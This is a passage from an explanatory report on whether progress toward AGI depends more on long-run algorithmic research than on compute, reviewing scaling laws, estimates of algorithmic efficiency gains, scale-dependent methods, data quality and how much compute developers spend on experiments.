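# Does AGI progress depend on long-run research more than on compute, and do the leading developers think so?

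## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though some definitions are stricter. Progress towards it comes from computing power ("compute"), the data that models learn from, and algorithms, the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. Developers have improved all three at once for more than a decade, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed.

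Some people hold that AGI progress comes mainly from deep, long-run algorithmic research, and that a shortage of compute does not hold this research back. If they are right, limits on AI chips or on the size of training runs would slow AI less than many people assume.

The claim has three parts. Each can be true or false on its own, though evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for all three. The first, contribution, is that better algorithms account for most of the gains, rather than more compute. The second, independence, is that finding better algorithms takes little compute. The third, depth, is that getting from today's systems to AGI requires long-run conceptual work that no number of small refinements can replace.

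Research is only partly independent of compute, because an idea can be developed with little compute but can't always be shown to work at scale without more. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a count of the compute behind well-known AI results, has an appendix of important work that used very little. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is roughly 10²⁰ operations). A large neural translation system of the same era took an estimated 79, nearly 900 times as much. But results from small models don't always hold in large ones. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for the observation that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas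 may only be useful in larger models. According to the same post, training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time on something as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, so someone who had the idea then could not have shown that it was worth pursuing.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scaling up existing models will not produce AGI until six problems in basic research are solved, among them continual learning, hierarchical planning and reliability. The rival view is that progress comes from accumulated refinements. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) attributed seven years of efficiency gains in image recognition to sparser networks, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train (batch normalisation and residual connections),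 automated search for better designs, and a better choice of model size. Together these cut the compute needed by a factor of 44, though none of them is a theory of intelligence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI coding agents to make this sort of tinkering far easier, but doubts that it will make models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, refinement could speed up a great deal while the basic research problems remain unsolved.

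The effect of limiting compute also depends on which parts of the claim are true. Suppose algorithms supply most of the gains, but each new one needs a large trial run before anyone can trust it. Then contribution is true but independence is false, and a shortage of chips slows research as well as training. Or suppose small refinements are enough to reach AGI, and researchers can find them on modest hardware. Then depth is false, but a limit on compute still does little to slow progress.

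### How a model is made, and where the compute goes

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of how a model is developed and used in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, which teaches the model to predict the next token, a word or part of one. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to draw out abilities that pretraining left latent. Pachocki concedes that algorithmic progress can blur the line between these phases. Once the model is ready, the developer runs it for users, a stage called inference.

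Developers use compute for three things. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Experiment compute is what researchers use to try out ideas, most of which never reach a final training run. Inference compute is used to run finished models. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) notes that a developer pays for training once, whereas the cost of inference grows with use.

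Most published figures cover training compute, and usually only for the final run. Hernandez and Brown list this as a limitation of their own work, which measured the compute used to train the finished model but not the compute used to develop it. An automated search for better designs can make the development compute far larger. Independence is a claim about experiment compute, so even an accurate figure for the final run cannot settle it.

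Inference compute has recently become part of the question too. OpenAI reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" for its most recent models. An AI system needs chips to do the thinking a person could do at a whiteboard, so even purely theoretical research depends more on compute as AI does more of it.

### What the measurements measure

Developers can predict fairly well how much a given increase in training compute will improve a model's predictions. The regularity goes by the name of a scaling law, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives its basic form:

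$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the model's loss, its average prediction error on data it has not seen, and *C* is compute (the same form works for model size or quantity of data). *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. *A* and *α* are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments, and *α* sets how fast loss falls toward the floor as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) established the pattern for language models, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude.

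*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the exponent at roughly 1/20, which is small. At that value, ignoring the floor, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The law is also only a fit to observations. Its slope differs between experimental regimes, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, and nobody has yet explained why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Any estimate far beyond the tested range therefore assumes, without proof, that the same trend continues.

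For language models the usual loss is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. On a held-out set of its own code, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If those are natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 40%. By Pachocki's account, this small improvement took the models from fluent conversation to productive step-by-step reasoning.

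Log-perplexity does not measure improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a developer train a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable model with less. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. If a developer doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. With the old methods, it would have needed six times its original compute to train an equally capable model.

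Because the two factors multiply, "most of the gains" has a clear meaning only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, algorithms account for about 61% of the sixfold rise in the example, and compute for 39%. If the contribution part of the claim is right, the real split is similar or favours algorithms more.

Three complications make a clear answer difficult. One is that the definition counts better data as algorithmic progress. The Epoch AI post suggests that data may account for most of this progress, and so calls the term a misnomer. Paying experts to write training examples, or generating them with another model, is hardly the deep research that the claim is about.

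Another complication is that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with the amount of training compute. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design that splits a model into specialised parts might be worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The research needed to invent the design is the same in both cases, and the additional gain comes with the extra compute, so whether to count that gain as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition. Such gains may be large, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers extrapolated evidence that two scale-dependent innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

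Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an existing model can already do. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one takes little compute, but someone has to train the large one first. A regulator can use the rate of catch-up to estimate how soon others will be able to copy a capability, but that rate is a much weaker guide to how soon the leading developer will reach the next one.

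### Two older positions

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built their own understanding into their programs, which helped for a while, until a simpler method that used far more computation overtook them. Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the compute available to them were fixed, while its price keeps falling exponentially, so a method that can use more compute wins over any period much longer than one research project.

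Sutton's essay recommends two methods, search and learning. Both are algorithms, and he wants researchers to look for more general ones, so people overstate his view when they read the essay, as they often do, as saying that algorithms do not matter. He objects to ideas that stop helping as compute grows. His view counts against the claim if the claim means that research can substitute for compute, but much less if it means that good general ideas are rare and valuable.

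OpenAI quantified both trends. *AI and compute* estimated the number of operations used to produce prominent results from 2012 to 2017, aiming for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012. Falling hardware costs explained part of the growth, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

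That pace looked hard to sustain even then. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, later argued that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors would slow it, and that progress would have to depend more on algorithms and talent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a more recent estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. That is still very fast but well below OpenAI's figure, which covers a different set of models.

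*AI and efficiency* and the accompanying paper by Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs until they matched it, then counted the operations each had needed. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. This result depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. It had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

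OpenAI compared the 44-fold gain from algorithms with the 11-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular improvement of chips, would have delivered over the same years. This comparison doesn't test the contribution part of the claim, because it leaves out the growth in compute that came from developers buying far more chips. Hernandez and Brown also made a calculation that includes this growth. Up to 2018, compute rose 300,000-fold and efficiency rose 25-fold, which together give a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Algorithms account for about a fifth of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

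Hernandez and Brown thought a factor of 25 was probably too low. Their method measures the fall in compute needed for a capability only after someone has achieved it. It misses the breakthroughs that made the capability possible, which they suggested might be worth another factor of 100 or more. An extra factor of 100 would raise the algorithms' share to about 38%. Algorithms would have needed an extra factor of 12,000 to match compute. Hernandez and Brown left open whether hardware or algorithms had mattered more, and a handful of results, mostly from image recognition, could hardly have settled the question.

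### Why the answer matters for a slowdown

A slowdown here means a deliberate reduction in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, whether developers choose it or governments enforce it. Existing models would stay in use, as Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Chips are the obvious thing to limit, because inspectors can count them. A new training method is harder to limit, because it can be written down in a few pages or remembered by an employee who changes jobs. In 2018, OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable" and algorithmic innovation difficult to track. If the claim is true in all its parts, a compute cap limits the input that governments can see, while most of the progress comes from research they cannot see. If research instead depends on compute for its experiments, the cap slows research too.

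The tests cover the parts of the claim in order. The first is contribution, tested with current estimates of how much algorithms and compute have each supplied. The second is independence, or whether researchers with plenty of ideas still have to wait for compute. The sudden speed-up of 2026 then serves as a check on both, since research and computing power were growing together. The third is depth, or whether AGI still needs ideas that nobody has had. The next section covers what the leading developers believe, for which their spending is as much evidence as their statements. The last covers the practical consequences, including what a limit on compute would slow and what a limit on research itself would require.

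## How to measure what algorithms and compute each contributed

Economists estimate how much of a country's growth came from adding workers and machines, and attribute the rest to productivity, meaning better use of those inputs. AI researchers do the same with training compute, and attribute the progress it doesn't explain to algorithms. But that remainder includes everything they didn't measure, so errors in the compute figures, better data and a flattering choice of benchmark can all be counted as algorithmic progress.

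### From a list of models to a percentage

A researcher needs three facts about each model: how much compute went into training it, when it came out, and how well it performs. The next step is to fit a line through the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use about the simplest version there is:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

*S* is a capability score and *C* is training compute. The slope *k* gives the rise in capability from more compute, and the height of the line, *b*, stands for the quality of the methods and data. When methods improve, *b* rises, and a developer can reach the same score with less compute. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by this factor:

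$$g_A = e^{\Delta b / k}$$

The last step compares this factor with *g*<sub>C</sub>, the factor by which developers increased their training compute in the same year. Effective compute grows by the product of the two, so the algorithms' share of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\ln g_A}{\ln g_A + \ln g_C}$$

Algorithms' share is above 50% when *g*<sub>A</sub> exceeds *g*<sub>C</sub>. The contribution part of the claim therefore depends on whether the compute needed to reach a given performance falls faster than developers' training compute rises.

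It is hard to estimate *k* and *b* separately because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so gains from one can easily be misattributed to the other.

### The record up to 2023

The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023. It collects results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and analyzes the 231 that had enough detail. It measures performance by how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Researchers have used these tests for so long that the scores of a 2012 recurrent network and a 2023 transformer can be compared.

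The fit starts from a scaling law with one term for the size of the model and one for the quantity of training data. Each term also shrinks with the date:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-d(Y-Y_0)}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), *D* the quantity of training data, *Y* the date of publication and *Y*<sub>0</sub> a reference year. The constants *a* and *d* measure how fast methods improve at using parameters and data. A year of better methods lowers the loss by as much as some increase in parameters and data would, so the researchers can express that year's progress as an equivalent increase in compute. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

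"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, in its preferred model, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, which later writers usually round to 3×. Epoch AI reports in its review of such estimates that updating the data left the central figure unchanged but widened the interval to 1.5× to 64× a year.

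If the central estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about 58% of the combined growth and algorithms about 42%. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ in efficiency by as much as a factor of 10,000.

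The researchers also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the predictions when added. By this measure, compute (larger models and more data) accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithms' share was about 41% between a recurrent network of 2012 and one of 2016, but only about 7% between an early transformer and GPT-3. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress was, if anything, slightly higher after 2018, so research had not obviously slowed down, but spending on compute had grown much faster. In an earlier study of image recognition that used a similar method, the algorithms' share was 25–70%.

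The best-known estimate for language models up to 2023 suggests that compute contributed more than algorithms, though algorithms had a large share. But the estimate may depend heavily on its assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any one date, when some plainly have better algorithms and data than others. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The review's writer, who worked on the 2024 study, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

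### Later estimates, and why they disagree

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so it is difficult to track progress on any one of them for long. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind with funding from the latter, therefore put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. They give each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability. A model's expected score is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. The single scale is possible because many of the models were tested on several of the same benchmarks.

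They then estimated *k* from families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in scale, so that they would not mistake better methods for more compute. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6× a year.

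Their figures roughly add up. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods supplied 0.297 of that, and compute growing 5× a year should add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, for a total of 0.57. But the estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on which model family supplies the slope. The two older families give 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50×. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out. They also get 9× a year if they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

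*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures, with the compute needed to match an existing capability falling by 16× to 60× a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a trend line to the models that needed the least training compute for their level of capability at the time. Epoch AI, which lists the work under the name Scher, records an overall guess of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

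Trend lines like these often rest on a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, in a year. Milder versions of this problem are harder to spot. If a trend begins with a model that used more compute than it needed, every later model looks like progress. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI post replied that the slopes stay high, at 16× to 26× a year, at several capability levels that don't include Grok or similar models.

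Other objections concern the benchmarks. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to have had reasoning training. That training can fairly be counted as algorithmic progress, but reasoning models also use more inference compute per answer, which the accounting does not include.

The estimates range from 3× to 60× for several reasons. They cover different periods, and progress may have sped up. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The 2024 study also measured performance by text prediction, while the later work used benchmarks, where post-training helps most. Finally, a trend line through each year's most efficient model will usually be steeper than one through all models.

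The estimate also depends on the level of performance that a researcher picks as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this with Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet comparison. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new design appears to have saved little. The old design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress.

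Even when estimates agree, they may not support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures with halving times of 8 months, 6 months (a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic) and 7½ months. It argues that they measure different things. Two concern training and are misleading for separate reasons, while the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models on the outputs of large ones.

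After reviewing all this, Epoch AI's reviewer guesses 10× a year for training as a whole, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and says his number might change from day to day. The estimate should carry about as much weight as a guess by someone who knows the literature well.

### What the estimates imply

Turning these rates into shares also requires the growth rate of training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 5× a year, a figure for deep-learning models from 2010 to 2022. The table applies this figure to each estimate.

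| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 59% |
| MIRI, low end | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 63% |
| MIRI, high end | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 72% |

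At 3× a year, for example, algorithms' share is ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5), or about 41%. Algorithms contribute more than compute only if they improve faster than 5× a year, a rate that lies inside the error bars of nearly every estimate. Epoch's interval alone allows a share anywhere from 30% to 71%. Any flat claim that algorithms matter more than compute, or less, therefore depends on which estimate is chosen.

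Because algorithms' share of progress is calculated from logarithms, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× only moves that share from 41% to 72%. On any of these central figures, both inputs mattered a great deal. The share also depends as much on spending as on research. If developers hardly increased training compute in a given year, algorithms would account for nearly all of that year's progress, even if progress was slow.

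The last two rows should count for less because they measure catch-up progress, part of which can come from imitating earlier models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities for about 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute would therefore show a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues exclude such distilled models from their data for this reason, so their 6× estimate, though its range is wide, is a better guide to the frontier than MIRI's 16×.

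### When the value of an algorithm depends on compute

All this accounting assumes that better methods raise *b* without changing *k*. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the old and new methods then give parallel lines, and the new one saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If a new method is scale-dependent, it also makes the line steeper, so the gap between the lines widens as compute grows. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem but lacked the data to test for scale dependence, so they assumed parallel lines.

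*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the main attempt to check this by experiment. The team began with ablations, removing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. They tested activation functions, normalisation, ways of encoding the position of words, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

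The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step up from the older design described below, gave a prediction that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the team measured a factor of 7.9. At this small scale, nothing the team tested came close to a factor of 22,000, and the total stayed below 100 even after adding published estimates for better data, tokenisers (which cut text into pieces) and other changes.

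The team then trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes to compare how quickly each improved with compute. They used the LSTM (the recurrent design that dominated language modelling before the transformer), a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without the refinements made after 2017. The two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so those refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

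In the fitted scaling laws, loss above the floor falls as *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern transformer and as *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute *C*, a transformer needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>0.72</sup> (the exponent is 0.067/0.093). Its advantage therefore grows as *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The team estimates the advantage at about 77× for 2017 compute budgets.

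Another scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data, rather than in the design of the network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model about 5.4 times larger and the training data 1.9 times larger. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The choice hardly matters at small scales, but the older rule wastes more compute as budgets grow. The MIT team calculated the gain from changing rules using published formulas. It had to assume that developers followed each rule while it was current, which is unclear for many models.

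When the estimates are extended to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, the switch from LSTM to transformer gives a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. A developer that had stayed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have gained only about 20× from algorithms, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

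The estimated total gain of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from small experiments. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. The LSTM results stop at around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which leaves about five orders of magnitude to extrapolate. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25% either way, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held to the measured results at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since nobody has spent years working out how to scale them. The finding that most of the gain comes from two changes is more reliable, because they keep a majority share in all the sensitivity tests.

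A scale-dependent method also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. For example, if transformers of the same modern design are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to a plainer transformer stays at 2×. The standard accounting can therefore show years of rapid algorithmic progress even when nobody has invented anything new.

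*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much of the apparent algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute. In an earlier version of the MIT results, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. Forethought used those results to calculate that a developer that had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP throughout would have gained 155-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the apparent progress disappears when compute is held at that level, and nearly all of what is left comes from the transformer.

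This changes the shares in the table. Suppose algorithms improved 3× a year and half of that gain, measured on a log scale, also needed growing compute. Then algorithms alone supplied about 20% of the growth in effective compute, compute alone 59%, and the two together the remaining 20%. On that assumption, algorithms alone could not supply more than half of the growth, however fast they improved.

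Crediting the joint part to compute would be just as wrong. On the fitted curves, a million-fold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by about 2.5 for an LSTM and by about 3.6 for a transformer. The transformer, introduced in 2017, therefore raised the return on the compute that developers bought afterwards. A single percentage for each input cannot express this, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

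The MIT team may even have underestimated how much depends on scale. They treat mixture-of-experts, a design that splits a network into specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. The gain is 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one study and 20× at only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other.

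Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to separate advances that need a lot of compute from those that help at any scale. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how much sooner a model with each advance reached the same loss as an unmodified one. The result is a ratio, and a value above 1 means the modified model got there sooner.

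| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The first three rows are the advances that the team classed as independent of compute. They helped at both sizes, and Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could go on improving if compute were frozen. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd for methods that are supposed to work equally well at every scale. The advances in the last two rows, classed as dependent on compute, did harm in the smaller model and almost none in the larger. That trend is in the expected direction, but they produced no saving at either size, and the experiment leaves open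 whether the trend continues.

The experiments covered only two model sizes, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, though fully training the larger model takes about 600,000. The MIT team found no such decline in the value of small refinements. The two groups agree that refinements which work on modest hardware reduce the compute needed by a small factor, and that the largest advance of the period was the transformer, whose benefits grew with compute. Sanderson and colleagues use the original 2017 results to estimate the transformer's gain at 20× to 50×, compared with about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

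This evidence suggests that past estimates overstated how much algorithms contributed independently of compute. It is weaker evidence about the future. Forethought points out that scale-dependence has mixed implications for predicting progress with compute held constant. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect less of it. But if each new scale makes a fresh set of methods worthwhile, the methods available at today's scale may be nothing like those of the past, and the historical rate is a poor guide to whether future progress will be faster or slower.

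### Better data and post-training

Better data may account for most of the remainder, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily filtered, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

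Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the effects of model design and data by pairing model designs with datasets from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the 2020s, with new optimisers, position encodings and normalisation methods introduced along the way. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a model that had learned which text improves training. On what the article calls a naive reading, better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and changes in model design contributed much less.

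Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison of training sets in which most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although a tenfold gain was claimed for one new collection. The MIT team ran no data experiments of their own. The 2024 study could not separate better data from better use of data either, so its estimate of 3× a year includes both.

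The benefit of filtering data may also depend on scale. Forethought mentions a paper which claims that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Synthetic data also takes compute to produce, since someone has to run a large model to write it, but most accounts leave this out.

The other large gap is post-training. The 2024 study, the MIT experiments and OpenAI's log-perplexity series all exclude it. The later benchmark studies include some of its effects, but developers publish so little about the compute it uses that nobody can estimate a trend. Epoch AI lists gains of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques, and of roughly 10× for the early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. The only yearly rate on its list is 3×, an informal figure that Anthropic gives without explaining its reasoning.

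Nobody has measured whether those gains grow with compute. Forethought thinks they likely do for the training behind reasoning models, which rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. A model has to solve some of these problems before there is anything to reward, and small models level off much earlier than large ones. But a clean experiment like the comparison of LSTMs and transformers would be hard even to design, because every earlier stage of training also affects the result, and because the main benefit is probably on unfamiliar problems, for which no agreed test exists.

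## How to tell whether research itself is limited by compute

If better algorithms supply half of all progress, which the central estimates allow, a limit on compute would slow that half too unless researchers could find the algorithms without much compute. Publicly available figures show roughly how much compute researchers use now, but it is harder to tell how much their work would suffer if they had less.

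### Why researchers run experiments

Researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a change to a model's design, data or training will help, so they try it and measure the result. They usually start with a small model, which costs little, and repeat the test at larger sizes before they risk the change in a final training run.

The main constraint on an experiment depends on its size. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with researchers from leading AI companies, who said that coding time is usually the main constraint on small experiments. More or faster programmers would therefore speed those up. Large experiments have to wait for chips, and one researcher described a backlog of experiments that were ready to run.

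Developers could do most research with little compute if small models were a reliable guide to large ones. One interviewee gave a counterexample, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team with only small models could have tried it and abandoned it.

In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, calls whether compute limits research a crux of the debate over how far software alone can advance AI. He says his team's research shows, roughly, that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, researchers who are short of compute would miss the most valuable discoveries first.

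### How much compute goes to experiments

The best public breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the models released around that time cost about $500 million. Most of this was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed had used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. About nine-tenths of the R&D compute therefore went to something other than final training runs.

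The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. The reports also spread part of the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share of this spending that went to final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Both companies spent far less than OpenAI and could learn from other developers' published work, yet they still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final runs.

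The remainder includes synthetic data and models that a developer trains but never releases, as well as experiments. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

More recent figures don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D's share was lower than the year before, but OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, so its R&D compute still grew almost threefold. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

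Experiments use a great deal of compute, but that doesn't show how far research would slow without it. Developers may be running many experiments of little value because they have the compute to run them. They might also be able to replace some experiments with more careful thought.

### What it would mean for compute to be a bottleneck

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a production function. A common one, applied to AI research, is:

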